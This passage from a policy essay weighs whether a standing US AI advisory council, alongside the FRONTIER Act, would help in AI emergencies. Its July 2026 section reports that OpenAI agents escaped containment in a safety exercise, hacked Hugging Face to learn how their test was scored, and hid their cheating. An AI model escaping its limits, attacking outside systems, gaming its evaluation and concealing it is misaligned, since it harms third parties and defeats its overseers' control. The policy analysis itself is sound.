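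*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, makes a similar point about classified results, calling for rules on who may see dangerous findings to be set before anyone produces the first one. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that its enlarged CAISI would need at least 18 months to reach full capacity. A president can appoint a task force in an afternoon, but it would start without those 18 months of preparation.

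Without powers prepared in advance, officials may also improvise badly. LawAI, a legal research group, argued in its commentary on the June draft that in one such case, events had apparently caught the government by surprise and it had scrambled to put together a heavy-handed response. According to LawAI, the government used legally questionable powers that were not designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process.

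These arguments support preparation more clearly than they support a council. An enlarged CAISI could hire the experts and obtain models from companies, and the NSC already brings the departments together. A separate AI council would be most useful if the NSC had too little staff or attention for AI, which is plausible after Trump's staff cuts. Even then, Congress could consider a protected AI staff within the NSC, which would avoid a dispute over which council should handle an attack.

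A council created by law would also outlast the president who signed the law. This matters because Trump revoked both of Joe Biden's main AI directives. However, the bill did less to protect expertise. After a change of administration, a new vice president would have chaired the council, a new presidential assistant would have run its staff, and both could have ignored their predecessors' plans. To preserve knowledge between administrations, a law would need to provide for career staff who stay when the president leaves.

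### The case against one

A president can ignore a council, as earlier presidents did with several bodies that Congress created. A fixed list of members may also leave out officials who matter in a particular crisis. The 2022 council would not have given automatic seats to the four current leaders of the Super Intelligence Force or to the health secretary, whose department would be important if someone used AI to design a virus. The vice president could have added these officials, but a fixed list is less useful the more often the chair has to add important members.

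A harder problem is that most of the technical knowledge is in the companies. Nguyen and colleagues report that companies currently give outside evaluators access to models at their own discretion, one release at a time, under a confidentiality agreement. Khan says the government lacks the access, testing methods and people it would need for a full evaluation.

Adding company executives to the council would bring knowledge but also create a conflict of interest. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded testing body modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Nguyen and colleagues support parts of this idea but want companies to commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. They also want the money for writing safety standards to come from outside the industry. Khan suggests that because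 there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Under either approach, the council would depend on another organization to test models.

The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a government able to shut down models quickly could also use that power against companies whose models produce content it dislikes. It calls for a clear threshold for action and for a judge to hear the government's case. The FRONTIER Act sets a numerical threshold, but its provisional orders could last up to 45 days mostly without court review. An advisory council would be safer in this respect because it could not shut anything down. That is a reason to give the council information but leave emergency powers with an official whom courts and Congress can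 hold responsible.

### What crisis exercises have tested

Several exercises have simulated AI emergencies. In June 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran a four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Virginia, where more than 50 specialists from government and industry worked through a security incident involving an AI system. A second exercise that September simulated an incident in the financial sector. CISA used both to write a guide for sharing information about such incidents, published in January 2025. The exercises tested how companies and officials would exchange information, but they did not address who should advise the president.

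The research organization RAND came closer to that question with an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which it described in a 2025 report. Players acting as senior NSC officials responded to a serious cyberattack without knowing whether the attacker was a foreign government or an AI system outside anyone's control. This uncertainty matters for the design of a council because responding to a foreign government calls for diplomats and soldiers, while responding to an uncontrolled AI system calls for engineers who can shut it down.

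Another exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, is a role-playing game about competition between governments and AI companies. In 2024, its organizers published lessons from 43 sessions. The game covers years of development rather than a single emergency, and the lessons come from the facilitators' observations, not a controlled experiment.

None of these exercises compared a standing council with an ad hoc group. To do so, organizers could give the same scenario to many teams and randomly choose half of them to receive a prepared staff, agreed procedures and a rehearsal. They could then measure how quickly each team identified the cause and whether it considered the main options. Even if the prepared teams did better, that would not show that a real president would listen to a council, since players have agreed to take part and lose nothing by hearing unwelcome advice.

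### A council in July 2026

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a more concrete test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to look for answers to their assignment. The models also tried to hide their cheating. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

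According to OpenAI's August technical report and *Fortune*, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

Suppose the 2022 council and the FRONTIER Act had both been in force for more than a year. The rest of this example is reasoning rather than evidence, because nobody can observe what would have happened in July under different laws.

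The council could not have done anything in the first hours, because even OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. A shutdown switch would also have been useless until someone knew it was needed. Only earlier work could have helped. The council might have recommended stricter isolation for tests of hacking ability, and the under secretary could have used the FRONTIER Act's rules on safety frameworks to press companies to adopt it.

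The council might have made more difference between 16 and 20 July, when Hugging Face had made the attack public but OpenAI had not yet traced it to its own agents. Council staff could have asked the intelligence agencies whether a foreign state was involved, and asked each large laboratory whether the agents were theirs. But the laboratories could have refused to answer, because the 2022 bill required only agencies to give the council information.

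The FRONTIER Act would have helped little at this point. It gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. If OpenAI first had those facts on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. Hugging Face would have had no duty to report unless it had trained a frontier model, though the bill lets any member of the public submit a report.

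OpenAI would probably have had to report even if the attack had caused no damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, points out that "loss of control" of a model counts as an incident even without injury or financial loss. Its author, who is not a lawyer, thinks this covers any model that breaks out of its test environment. That seems right, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

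A power to require every laboratory to search its records within a day of a reported attack would have been more useful than the 72-hour rule. Such searches might have identified the agents up to three days sooner. OpenAI did not move to contain the agents until 20 July, so earlier identification would have mattered if they could still do harm.

Over the following weeks, the question would have been whether to restrict OpenAI's work. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government could learn about small incidents but act only on large ones. This is partly true, but the legal test is what a model might do next, not what it has already done. The commerce secretary could have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face might soon attack a hospital or a bank. OpenAI could have replied that it had contained them.

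A council could have improved this decision by bringing in departments that the secretary was not required to consult. The defense secretary might have known which military systems depended on the same models, and the treasury secretary might have known which banks did. But the council would have had no legal power over the order, so the secretary who made the decision could have ignored its advice.

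The law's timetable would also have affected what evidence was available. A provisional order issued on 21 July would have lapsed by 4 September. OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood published their reports on the attack on 26 August, before the order would have lapsed. But if OpenAI had asked for a hearing on 24 July, the secretary would have had to rule by 23 August, before the reports came out. The council's staff could have gathered some of the same evidence earlier if the law let them see OpenAI's records.

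Over the following months, a council's clearest advantage would have been time. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, 76 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. A standing staff could have started on a plan in July and might have had a draft by then.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that on 14 September Trump dismissed industry leaders' calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". His views therefore explain at least part of the delay, and a council could not have changed them by having its papers ready. Saving those 76 days would have helped much more under a president who wanted to act but had no plan.

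Prepared drafts did help in Congress. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act three days after OpenAI identified its agents, having negotiated for months over the broader draft they released in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, when the House was about to leave for the elections.
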